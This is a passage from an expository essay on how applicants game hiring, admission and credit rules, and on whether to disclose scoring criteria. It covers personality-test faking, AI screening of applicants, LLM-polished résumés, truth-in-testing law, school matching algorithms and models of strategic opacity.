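Klehe and colleagues are most worried about large employers that use the same interview for years. Former applicants talk about the interview, and some companies sell what those applicants know, so some new applicants learn the criteria and others don't. Telling every applicant the criteria would remove this advantage, but not all of the advantage of coaching. In one study of promotions in a city's police and fire departments, all applicants received a list of the skills the interview covered, and those who attended a two-hour coaching session still scored better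 than those who declined it. The applicants who attended may have been more ambitious, so the study doesn't show how much the coaching itself helped.

### Faking in personality tests

Faking is easier on a personality questionnaire than in an assessment centre, because applicants only have to describe themselves. Birkeland and colleagues combined 33 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) and found that job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability. The differences in extraversion and openness were much smaller. Applicants seem to have a good idea of which traits employers want, even if nobody tells them.

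Faking damages construct validity. As Kleinmann and colleagues explain, applicants' answers about unrelated traits become correlated, as if everyone were describing the same ideal employee. Yet the questionnaires largely keep their ability to predict job performance. This may be another effect of guessing the criteria, since people who can describe the ideal employee also tend to do well in interviews and assessment centres. However, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) cites research in which people who misrepresented themselves performed worse on the job.

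Even when validity barely changes, honest applicants can lose a lot. Suppose that one in ten applicants raises their score by a full standard deviation by faking, that faking is unrelated to ability, and that the employer hires the top 5 percent. Validity of 0.30 would fall only to 0.29, but the fakers would get about 40 percent of the jobs. An honest applicant's chance of being hired would drop from 5 percent to 3.3 percent. The new employees' average performance would fall from 0.62 to 0.57 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, and the employer might never notice.

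### The union that wanted to see the test

In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the US Supreme Court had to decide who may see a hiring test. Ten workers at a Michigan power plant had applied for six better jobs there, and the company rejected all ten because none reached an acceptable score on its aptitude tests. It filled the jobs from outside their bargaining unit. Their union filed a grievance and asked for the tests, the workers' answer sheets and their scores.

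The company handed over studies of the tests' validity but not the tests. It offered to show the tests to a psychologist chosen by the union, and to release the scores of workers who consented. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, on condition that the union kept the tests away from workers who might take them.

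The Supreme Court sided with the company. It doubted that anyone could punish the union for breaking the Board's conditions, and it saw no penalty for an accidental leak, which it considered the more realistic danger. It also held that the company could require workers' consent before releasing their scores.

The case is a better argument for protecting test questions than for keeping dimensions secret. An aptitude question has a right answer, and someone who has seen it can score well without having the aptitude. An applicant who knows that a question is about leadership still has to come up with a good answer. The company's offer of an outside psychologist would have let the union check the tests without teaching anyone how to pass them. The Court did not say that unions could never examine a test.

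### Knowing only that an AI will decide

Many employers now tell applicants that an AI will assess them but don't disclose its criteria. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen and colleagues found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those who expected the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 vs. 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82) than those who expected a person. They also believed much more strongly that their assessor valued analytical traits.

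The effect also appeared when the researchers advertised a real job for an event planner on the freelancing platform Upwork. The 278 applicants were slightly more likely to call themselves analytical if the ad said an AI would assess them, although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

The participants were trying to guess the criteria, with only a popular idea about AI to go on. PsyPost (2026), a psychology news site, reports that the effect vanished when the researchers first had people imagine an AI that was good at understanding emotions. It also describes a simulation in which more than a quarter of the people who passed a strict cutoff for analytical thinking when assessed by AI would have failed it when assessed by a human.

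The experiments did not measure job performance, so they don't show that the AI would choose worse employees. But in a representative American sample the effect was stronger among younger people, so a tool that does reward analytical answers could disadvantage older applicants.

*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), an article for managers by the same researchers, recommends "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. This would stop applicants from acting on a false belief, but it would also give them the information that may have lowered validity in the assessment centre. Still, an employer who has to announce the AI probably does better to name the dimensions too, since applicants will otherwise adapt to criteria they have made up. An experiment that compared all three options, with supervisors' ratings as the outcome, would help to settle this.

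### Résumés that a language model can polish

Applicants can also use AI to guess the criteria. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers who used AI tools to pick out key terms in job ads and put them into their résumés and cover letters. They were trying to get past the screening software to a human reader because they believed the software put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, some of this tailoring corrected for the software's errors.

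Better writing tools make a polished application less informative. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines 5 million cover letters on a freelancing platform where some members had access to an AI writing tool. Access raised the tailoring of letters to the job by a modest 0.16 standard deviations on average, though that average includes people who never used the tool. If a program can write a tailored letter in seconds, the letter is weaker evidence that the applicant read the ad carefully and wanted this particular job.

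Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer that can observe applicants' qualifications and work history but has to rely on what they say about everything else. The more applicants with the same record differ in how easily they can embellish, the less weight the employer should put on their claims. In the limit, it should ignore those claims and hire on the record alone. This would be hard on people with thin records, so Qian and Yu propose two tracks. Applicants with strong records get in directly, and some of the others can qualify through what they submit.

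According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models that screen résumés are biased toward résumés they wrote themselves. An applicant who finds out which model an employer uses could exploit this by writing a résumé with the same model, even though the employer never meant to reward that. Simple measures, such as changing the model's instructions or taking a majority vote among several models, reduce the bias substantially.

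In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hong and colleagues (2025) address unequal access to writing tools by having the employer run every résumé through a language model. The employer considers the new version alongside the original, so each applicant has two chances to pass. Someone who wrote her résumé without help gains more than someone who already used the best tool. Cohen and colleagues prove that with more and more rewritten versions, the outcome no longer depends on which tools an applicant's group could use. They also tried the two-version scheme on real résumés with an open-source screening program.

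The scheme allows gaming but is meant to make it equally easy for everyone, which fits the earlier finding that most of the harm to a ranking comes from uneven gaming. However, it can only even out the wording, so if an applicant invents a former employer, the second version will still contain the lie.

### What American employers must reveal

Two American laws require employers to disclose roughly what the psychologists disclosed in their experiments. Before an employer uses AI to analyse recorded interviews, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act requires it to explain to applicants how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and to get their consent. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to tell applicants in advance which qualifications and characteristics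 the tools will assess. Neither law requires employers to reveal weights, cutoffs or model answers. California's rules on automated decisions will add to these duties from January 2027.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may require more if an employer gets a report on an applicant from another company. The employer must tell her about the report in a separate document and get her written permission (JD Supra, *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*). If it plans to reject her because of the report, it must first send her a notice, then a second one after a reasonable wait (law firm Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026). The wait gives her time to point out mistakes.

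Whether this covers AI screening is the main question in a lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) alleges that the company builds profiles of applicants from sources such as social media and location data, and that applicants have no real chance to see or dispute the resulting report. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

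Applicants suing Workday, another maker of hiring software, allege that its tools screen people out because of their race, age or disability. In June 2026 a federal court in California let claims under state law go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. Even if the applicants win, employers might have to change the tools but not explain them to the people they reject.

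A win against Eightfold would give applicants more information about how its software assesses them. The software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). A rejected applicant who saw that she had been labeled an "introvert" could dispute the label if it was wrong, but she could also make her next application sound more outgoing.

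## Admission tests and rules that applicants can plan around

In March 1979 the US Supreme Court let Detroit Edison withhold its aptitude tests from the workers' union. A few months later, New York State passed a law requiring the companies behind university admission tests to publish their questions.

### New York's truth-in-testing law

New York's disclosure law applies to standardised tests such as the SAT, which many American colleges use to compare applicants. Within 30 days of releasing the results, the test company must file the questions that counted towards the score, the correct answers, and the rules for converting the number of correct answers into the reported score. Test takers can also get copies of the questions and their own answers, according to the law's current text (New York State Senate, *Disclosure of test contents*). Education Week (1990) reported that consumer and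 civil rights groups had lobbied hard for the law, and that it was still the only one of its kind in the country in 1990.

This is full disclosure, but only after the test. Learning the answer to a question directly helps someone only if the company reuses that question. The companies objected mainly that they do need to reuse questions. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), warned that it would have to pay for a new test each time and would eventually run out of good questions.

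The sponsors of the SAT and two other large tests adapted by cutting test dates in New York and adding them elsewhere, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York in *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995). They also sold the tests they had disclosed. These sales earned them millions, according to *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests.

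The AAMC never had to comply. It sued in 1979, arguing that the law conflicted with its copyright, and a few months later a federal court blocked enforcement against it. The main issue was whether publishing the test questions would destroy their value, which depended on whether the AAMC could reuse them. New York's expert, Walter Haney of Boston College, thought it "entirely conceivable" that it could. After the lower court ruled for the AAMC in 1990, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the decision in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991) because that issue was still in dispute. But it kept the ban on enforcement while the lower court reconsidered the case.

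The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, had meanwhile filed its own suit with other test makers. *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) reports that they wanted to offer some tests in New York without disclosing them. By 1995 Haney's evidence helped the state less. He still found it plausible that published questions could be reused, but said he would not recommend it without more research. The district court concluded that published questions had lost most or all of their value to the companies. New York replied that the research was missing because the companies controlled the tests and the data, which seems a fair complaint.

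The court settled on a compromise until it could decide the whole case. The College Board had to disclose up to four SAT forms a year (a form is one complete version of a test) and could keep any others secret, as long as it told students in advance which tests they would not get back. The state legislature later wrote similar exceptions into the law, which now requires only one MCAT form to be filed every four years.

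The SAT has since changed in a way that lawmakers did not anticipate. American students have taken it on computers since March 2024 (College Board, *Digital SAT Launches Across the Country*, 2024), and each student gets a different but comparable set of questions (College Board, *Providing Unmatched Flexibility, Stability, and Access*). The service that sent students their questions and answers is not available for the digital test (College Board, *SAT Score Verification*).

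The law's exception for the SAT bases the number of forms to disclose only on "paper-and-pencil" test dates. A literal reading requires no disclosure of forms for a test with no such dates, although a court might not accept that reading. A separate rule, New York State Senate's *Test subject review of computerized test*, lets people review the questions from computerised tests, but it covers only companies that already gave such a test in 1994.

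### Old questions and live ones

Publishing an old test seems to have little effect on scores on a new one. Stricker (1982), in *Test Disclosure and Retest Performance on the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, drew three random samples of New York students who took the SAT in May 1981 and again that October, with different questions. Two groups received their old test by post, one with a letter encouraging them to use it, and the third received nothing. In October all three groups had similar scores, and the scores agreed about equally well with other measures of ability taken at the time. Sending out the old test therefore did no visible harm, but studying one could still help, since many students may have left the envelope unopened.

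However, disclosing live questions, meaning those that a company will use again, can raise scores. Angelis, Hale and Thibodeau (1980), in *Effects of Item Disclosure on TOEFL Performance*, gave students old forms of an English test for foreign applicants and then tested them on questions from those forms. Scores rose for every type of question. The effect was smaller for students who received 12 forms than for those who received six, apparently because both groups studied for about the same time, so the first group spent less time on each question.

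Haney expected that with enough published questions, learning English would become easier than memorising answers. Miller and colleagues found that a rule based on a mere sign can still bring about improvement under the same condition. The test companies objected that the TOEFL researchers had suggested reusing questions only for college course-placement tests, where less is at stake.

Test questions still in use sometimes leak to only some applicants. In a 1983 case summarised in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass’n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian*, the owner of a coaching company had taken the MCAT eight times, and the dispute concerned 879 questions in his practice material. Up to half of the MCAT's questions appear in more than one version of the test, so his customers had a good chance of seeing some of them on the real test. Other applicants had no such help, and gaming harms a ranking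 most when only some applicants can do it.

Leaked questions can also distort the scores of people who never saw them. Test companies repeat some questions across different forms of a test to find out whether one form is harder than another. If a group of students does well on these shared questions only because the questions have leaked, the company will think the group is unusually able. When the same students do no better than average on the new questions, the company will conclude that the new form is hard and raise everyone's scores to compensate. New York's law avoids much of this problem because companies only have to publish questions that count towards the score, and they can put the shared questions in a section that doesn't count.

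### How much coaching helps

Coaching raises SAT scores by much less than many parents believe. Donald Powers and Donald Rock (1999), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I: Reasoning Test Scores*, compared coached students with similar uncoached ones and estimated gains of about 8 points on the verbal part and 18 on mathematics, each scored from 200 to 800. Derek Briggs (2009), reviewing the research in *Preparation for College Admission Exams*, put the combined gain at about 30 points. Students who take a course often improve by more than this, but so do many who simply retake the test.

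A gain of that size hardly affects predictive validity. If combined scores have a standard deviation of 200 points, and half of the applicants get 30 extra points unrelated to ability, validity falls from 0.50 to 0.499 under the earlier formula for uneven gaming. Some of the 30 points may also reflect real improvement in skills that the course teaches, such as algebra.

Coaching can still decide individual cases. Briggs also reports a survey in which a substantial minority of colleges either used a cutoff score or said that a small score increase could noticeably improve an applicant's chances. For an applicant just below a cutoff, 30 points may be worth the price of a course, and applicants whose families can't afford one lose places to those who take it. New York used this inequality as an argument for disclosure, because published tests give everyone something to practise with.

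### What European candidates can see of their exams

In the European Union, candidates have a right to see their own exam answers, but not necessarily the questions. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same accounting exam four times and asked the professional body that ran it for his script. It refused, saying that an exam script was not personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are his personal data, so the right of access covers them, but that the exam questions are not his personal data.

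The Court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way. The Court also held that the right to have personal data corrected does not let candidates correct wrong answers after the exam. They could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts or lost some of the pages.

How much this reveals about the marking depends on the exam. Comments on an essay, such as "no discussion of risk", show a candidate what the examiner was looking for, which he can use at the next attempt. A list of his multiple-choice answers without the questions would be almost useless to him. Access under the judgment therefore reveals little about tests that reuse a fixed stock of questions, where gaming is most dangerous. Some cases remain awkward, because a long written answer often makes the question obvious.

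### The top ten percent in Texas

After a court barred Texas's public universities from considering race, the state guaranteed every student in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any of them. The rule took effect in 1998 and covered the two most sought-after universities, the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M (the flagships). Applicants know the only criterion and the exact cutoff. In principle, the rule is easy to game, since a student who would narrowly miss the top tenth at a strong school can go to a weaker one.

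Cullen, Long and Reback, in *Jockeying for Position*, looked for families who did this. They followed six year groups from 8th grade, at about age 14, to 10th grade. Three of the groups chose a high school before the rule and three after it. For each school, the researchers used 8th-grade test scores to estimate how good a student had to be to reach the top tenth. Some students could raise their chance of reaching it by at least 20 percentage points by picking a different school nearby. The researchers compared these students with equally able students who could not.

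Cullen and colleagues first found that the standard needed to reach the top tenth had changed at many schools. But a similar change appeared when they repeated the analysis with a measure that school choice could not affect, because test scores across Texas were becoming more alike for other reasons. They therefore fixed every school's standard at its level for the first year group, so that only a change in where students enrolled could affect the result.

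With this correction, students who had something to gain did choose schools with slightly lower standards after 1998. In the last year group, 12,675 students had such an opportunity, and about 140 of them (1.1 percent) went to a different school because of the rule. Most of the others would never have applied to a flagship. Among students likely to apply to one, the share was 5.2 percent.

Cullen and colleagues think the true share is higher, because parents know more about their children than test scores show and some families will have moved before 8th grade. As a rough check, in a survey of Texas students, 10 percent of those who changed high schools between 2002 and 2004 said they did so to improve their class rank.

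The students who gamed the rule made a real sacrifice, because they ended up at schools where the standard for the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower on average. They often did this by staying at the local school instead of going to a selective one. Their choice of school made them no better qualified, although their new classmates may have benefited from having them there.

The students pushed out of the top tenth were mostly black and Hispanic. About one in five of the white students who switched displaced a black or Hispanic student. Black and Hispanic students who switched also tended to displace other minority students, and on average displaced no white students. Gaming therefore worked against the rule's purpose, though the numbers were too small to change the make-up of the top tenth much.

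Publishing the rule also had a large benefit. For students outside the top tenth, the University of Texas at Austin calculated a personal score from essays and other material, using weights it never published. Kapor (2024), in *Transparency and Percent Plans*, argues that this kind of uncertainty kept good students from applying, especially those from poorer schools, who knew little about how the university would judge them. Using a 2002 survey of high school seniors and a statistical model of how students apply, he estimates that the rule raised a top-tenth student's chance of attending a flagship by 9.1 percentage points, with two thirds of the increase coming from students knowing that they would get in.

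The students the guarantee drew in also got better grades than those they displaced, and were more likely to stay. Kapor finds that a published rule using the universities' own weights on grades and test scores would also have improved academic results, so the gains did not depend on class rank being an especially good criterion.

Nine percent of the top tenth in a state the size of Texas is well over a thousand students a year, compared with about 140 who switched schools in the districts that Cullen and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, because one figure depends on a model and the other is probably too low, but it suggests that in the early years far more good students applied because of the guarantee than switched schools to exploit it. That may have changed since, because by 2009 the rule filled 81 percent of the places at Austin, which left fewer for everyone else and made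 a top-tenth rank more valuable.

### Changing the procedure instead of hiding it

Many cities ask families to rank the state schools they want, then use a computer to assign places. The input that families can game is their own ranking. Suppose three students, Ana, Ben and Cleo, want places at three schools with one free place each.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
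| Ana | North | South | East |
| Ben | North | South | East |
| Cleo | South | North | East |

North gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo, perhaps because Ben lives closest. South gives priority to Ana, then Ben, then Cleo. East takes anyone.

Until 2005, Boston assigned school places in rounds, and each assignment was final. In a simple example, Ana and Ben both ask for North in the first round, and Ben gets it. Cleo, the only one to ask for South, gets it. In the second round Ana asks for South but is turned away because it's full, even though she has higher priority there than Cleo. She ends up at East, her last choice. If she had pretended South was her favourite, she would have got it in the first round.

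A parents' group in Boston taught its members to rank schools strategically, for example by naming a less popular school as a safe second choice. Other families did not know to do this. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2005), in *The Boston Public School Match*, found that 19 percent of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and that about 27 percent of these got none of the schools on their list. Some may have understood the risk and taken it, but many probably just followed the form's instruction to list their preferences.

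Boston then switched to deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Under this procedure, all admissions are provisional until the end. In the first round, North again admits Ben and rejects Ana, and South admits Cleo. Ana then applies to South, which prefers her and admits her in place of Cleo. Cleo applies to North, which prefers Ben, and then to East, which admits her. Ana gets her second choice without lying about her preferences.

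A truthful list is the best strategy here because a student loses nothing by asking for a school that rejects her. When North turns Ana away, South considers her as if she had asked there first. Economists call such a procedure strategy-proof, meaning that no student can do better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. The city can therefore publish every detail of the procedure, since a family that understands it perfectly has no advantage over one that just lists schools in its true order of preference. Cleo is worse off under the change, but she had got South only because Ana made a mistake.

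The guarantee covers only the list. A family can still rent a flat near North to get priority there, or pay for coaching if a school ranks students by a test. The guarantee also fails when the list is too short to include every acceptable school, because a student who fills it with popular schools may end up without a place. Some applicants misreport their preferences even when doing so cannot help them. In an Israeli matching system for psychology degrees, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found that a sizeable minority of applicants ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one.

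### New York City's lottery numbers

New York City has used deferred acceptance to assign students to high schools since 2003. Many schools have more applicants with the same priority than they have places, and the city breaks the ties with a random number for each student. For years it did not routinely tell families their child's number, so they could not know whether the child had simply been unlucky or check that the city had followed its own rules.

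Amélie Marian, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, sought help from parents. Her paper *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023) describes how families obtained their children's numbers from the city and shared them along with their results. Each number was a string of 32 characters in base 16, which looks like gibberish but is easy to read once explained. The first two characters show roughly where a student ranks. For example, "1a" equals 26, and there are 256 possible values, so about 10 percent of students have a better number. By comparing numbers and results, parents could estimate how good a number had to be for a particular school.

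A student cannot game a lottery number, because nobody can change it, but she can use it to plan. City students could list at most 12 programmes, so a student with a very bad number would be wise to include some that are easy to get into. A student with room to list every school she would accept gains nothing from knowing her number. If only the parents who followed Marian's work knew their numbers, secrecy gave them an advantage over other parents, which publishing the numbers removes. The city has since let families look up their number before they apply.

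Parents who volunteer their results online are probably better informed than average, and perhaps more often disappointed, so estimates based on their data could be poor for less popular schools. This matters less for checking how the numbers work, because even a few hundred examples would reveal a serious error.

### France's Parcoursup

Most French school leavers apply to university through Parcoursup, a national platform that replaced an older system in 2018. The government published the code of the central program that sends out offers. But each course first ranks its own applicants, and many universities do this with their own formulas, which they did not publish. Under the 2018 law, a rejected applicant could ask for the criteria and the reasons for her own rejection. Other people, including student unions, could not get the formulas.

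The law's justification was the secrecy of deliberations, which lets the teachers who judge applicants discuss them freely. This reason is separate from protecting trade secrets or preventing gaming. It makes more sense when a committee argues over each file than when a spreadsheet multiplies school marks by fixed weights.

In April 2020, France's Constitutional Council ruled on a challenge to the law by the student union UNEF. The Council derived a right of access to official documents from the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. It upheld the law on the condition that each university publish a report after the admission round stating the criteria it had used and, where relevant, how far it had relied on an algorithm. It did not require universities to publish their formulas.

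A report published afterwards is too late to help that year's applicants plan, but next year's applicants can read it. Since 2023 the platform has also shown applicants, before they apply, the approximate percentage weight of broad groups of criteria, such as school results or motivation. Applicants still can't calculate their scores from these weights, because they don't know how a course compares a 14 out of 20 from a demanding school with a 16 from a lenient one.

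The public also has the most reason to want details about that comparison. In 2019 France's Defender of Rights, an official ombudsman, warned that ranking applicants by the school they come from could amount to discrimination. The risk of gaming looks smaller, at least late in the process, because students have already earned most of the marks that count by the time they apply. They can plan earlier, for instance by choosing mathematics at 15 because a course favours it, but for an engineering degree this would mostly count as improvement rather than gaming.

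### When software reads the essay

American colleges have begun to use AI to assess essays, the part of an application that is hardest to score by formula. In 2025 Virginia Tech announced that an AI model would replace one of the two human readers of applicants' short essays. The model and the remaining reader each score the essay on a 12-point scale, and another person steps in if their scores differ by more than two points. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew criticism after its student newspaper reported that it used AI to assess the grammar and style of essays.

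An applicant can't learn what separates a high score from a low one just from knowing that software will read her essay or how the university settles disagreements. She may instead rely on popular ideas about what machines score highly, as people did in Goergen and colleagues' experiments.

Some evidence suggests that AI can find useful information in essays. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), Benjamin Lira, Angela Duckworth and colleagues trained a language model to identify seven qualities, such as leadership and perseverance, in short essays about activities outside school. Its ratings modestly predicted who would finish college. But the applicants had written those essays for human readers, and applicants who know that a model scores essays for perseverance can all mention it.

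The Educational Testing Service, which makes the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) for postgraduate applicants, publishes a description of what an essay needs for each score from 0 to 6. It uses both a human reader and a computer program to score the essays. The published criteria include well-chosen examples and a clear structure, so an applicant who meets them has written a better essay.

E-rater, a program that scores essays, measures only proxies for the qualities it is meant to score. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers and colleagues invited experts to write essays that an early version would score too high. The most successful entrant wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times. This would not have fooled a human reader, and the researchers advised against letting the program score essays alone.

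## Keeping the scoring rule secret

In 1830 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject their exam would test, so that they would have to study all of it. Decision-makers who keep their scoring rules secret, as the German credit bureau SCHUFA did for years, similarly assume that applicants can't put all their effort into what counts if they don't know what it is.

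### Uncertain weights and balanced effort

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when Bentham's idea is right. One of their examples is the magazine U.S. News, which ranked American law schools and published its weights. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, or created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would be less open about its method.

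In the model, an employee works on two tasks. One is easier for her, but only she knows which. The employer needs both done and can measure her performance on each with some error. If the employer announces equal pay for both, she does only the easier one. The employer can't fix this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which one that is. Letting employees choose between two contracts doesn't work either, because at least one type of employee would pick a contract that lets her do only her easier task.

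Suppose instead that the employer announces a coin toss, and will reveal only after the work is done which task pays more. An employee who dislikes risk will now work on both, so that her pay depends less on the toss. If the toss decides which single task she is paid for, at 1 unit of pay per unit of performance, the gap between her efforts on the two tasks is

ln(λ) / r,

where λ is how many times as costly the harder task is for her and r is how much she dislikes risk. With λ = 1.2 and r = 4, a value from the paper's own examples, she puts 55 percent of her effort into the easier task and 45 percent into the harder one. With r = 2, the split is 61 to 39. If she doesn't mind risk at all, she goes back to doing only the easier task.

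This balance makes her pay less predictable. With the measurement error from the same examples, the extra risk compared with an open scheme that demands the same effort is as bad for her as losing about 12 percent of her expected performance pay. Most of this risk arises because a single imperfect measurement now decides what she earns, and little of it comes from the coin toss itself. In the model, the employer has to compensate her for the risk, or she would turn down the job. A lender that keeps its weights secret normally doesn't compensate applicants for the uncertainty, so it may choose more secrecy than is good for everyone together.

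Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not sufficiently averse to risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balanced effort. They also mention a related model in which each task either succeeds or fails, and random weights would not balance effort at all. This is a reason not to apply the result directly to loans, where the answer is yes or no.

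The employee also knows both possible pay rules and the odds of each, whereas SCHUFA kept its formula secret. Both of her tasks are useful. If one of them were faking a feature, the employer would not want her to divide her effort evenly.

### Announcing what a test covers

Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares a test with police patrols on a road. If there are few patrols and drivers don't know where they are, the risk of being caught on any one stretch may be too small to slow anyone down. Announcing the patrols' locations at least makes people slow down there. If drivers are easy to deter, hidden patrols work better because people drive carefully everywhere.

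Suppose a course has ten topics and the exam covers three, each worth 10 units to a student who has learned it. Learning a topic takes a quick student 2 units of effort and a slow student 5. If the school announces the three topics, both students learn only those three. If it keeps them secret, each topic has a 30 percent chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 3 units on average, which is enough for the quick student to learn all ten but too little for the slow student to learn any.

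| | Quick student learns | Slow student learns |
|---|---|---|
| School announces the three topics | 3 topics | 3 topics |
| School keeps them secret | 10 topics | None |

Whether secrecy is better depends on what the school wants. It might prefer to announce the topics so that the slow student learns something. A university that wants to tell the two students apart would prefer secrecy, because both get full marks when the topics are announced. A longer exam can also get the slow student to learn. If this one covered six topics, each would be worth 6 units on average even under secrecy, and the slow student would learn all ten too. Lazear's result therefore depends on the cost of testing as well as the effort of learning.

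The students in this example know the ten topics and the odds, and all their preparation is real learning. If the topics were instead tricks for raising a score, secrecy would make the quick student waste 20 units of effort on them instead of 6.

### When applicants guess wrong

Bentham's candidates knew the syllabus, but people who apply to a lender with a secret rule often have to infer it from what happened to others. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that has built its rule to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it. Applicants estimate the rule from past decisions and change their features to suit the estimate. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate in this situation minus its error rate if it had published the same rule.

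In the earlier lender example, applicants can afford to buy up to 8 points, and their starting scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose now that applicants will repay if and only if they start with 60 or more, and that the lender sets its cutoff at 68. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who starts between 60 and 68 buys the missing points, and nobody who starts below 60 finds buying points worthwhile. The lender therefore approves everyone who will repay and no one else.

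Now suppose the lender keeps its cutoff of 68 secret and applicants guess 67. Those who start between 59 and 67 buy just enough points to reach 67, and those between 67 and 68 do nothing because they think they are safe. The lender refuses both groups, including every good borrower who started between 60 and 68. These borrowers make up 29 percent of all applicants. Yet the guess was wrong by only one point, and only 3 percent of applicants started between 67 and 68, where the real and guessed cutoffs give different results.

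A guess of 69 would do much less harm. The lender would lose only the good borrowers between 60 and 61, about 4 percent of applicants, who would wrongly think they could not afford to reach the cutoff. Cautious applicants might therefore aim a little high, which would reduce the damage, but those who start near 60 have no money left for a safety margin.

Secrecy can also lower the error rate. In the model, it changes results only from acceptance to refusal, so the lender gains if most of the applicants it newly refuses would have defaulted. But secrecy is certain to raise the error rate, making the price of opacity positive, if it changes the result for more than twice as many applicants as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule gets 5 percent of applicants wrong, and secrecy would lead the lender to refuse another 15 percent. At most 5 of those 15 percentage points can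 be defaulters whom the published rule accepted. At least 10 are good borrowers, so the error rate rises by at least 5 percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues also tested this on about 20,000 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and still by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. The researchers simulated the gaming and treated Prosper's own risk ratings as the truth instead of checking who repaid. The experiment therefore shows how much small errors in guessing the rule can reduce accuracy with realistic data, but not how much accuracy real lenders lose.

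The damage comes from keeping the rule secret while using a cutoff meant for people who know it. If nobody could change their score, the lender in the example could have kept its cutoff at 60. If the lender knew exactly what applicants would guess, it could choose a rule that accounted for those guesses. Ghalme and colleagues show that such a lender could learn a good rule from data. But a lender usually knows less about applicants' guesses than about how they would respond to a published cutoff.

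### Applicants who remember old rules

Applicants have a harder time guessing the rule when the decision-maker keeps changing it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* compares a decision-maker that announces its current rule with one that hides it. When the current rule is hidden, applicants know only the earlier rules and respond to an average of them that gives recent rules more weight. Hiding the rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that depends on how long applicants remember past rules, or on how many different profiles applicants can disguise as the same one.

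Memory matters because borrowers who aren't told the current rule rely on past ones. Suppose a good borrower can submit either a bank statement or a payslip, but not both. A lender has accepted bank statements for years, then discovers that they are easy to forge and switches to payslips. If it announces the change, the next good borrower submits a payslip. If it doesn't, she goes by a weighted average of past rules and submits a bank statement, and the lender refuses her. If each older rule counts 90 percent as much as the one that followed it, the lender will refuse seven good borrowers before the new rule outweighs the old one. At 99 percent, it will refuse 69.

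Disguises make it harder for the lender to learn from its mistakes. Suppose applicants have one of three kinds of record, A, B or C, and only those with one kind reliably repay. The lender doesn't yet know which kind, and for now it refuses everyone. Anyone can make their record look like a fourth kind, D. If the lender announces that it accepts nobody, applicants have no reason to disguise their records. When it later discovers that it refused a good borrower with record B, it knows which kind to accept. If it hides the rule, that borrower may have submitted D in the hope that the lender accepts it. The lender then learns that it made a mistake, but not which kind of record it should accept. With thirty kinds of record that can pass for D, it could make many more mistakes before finding out.

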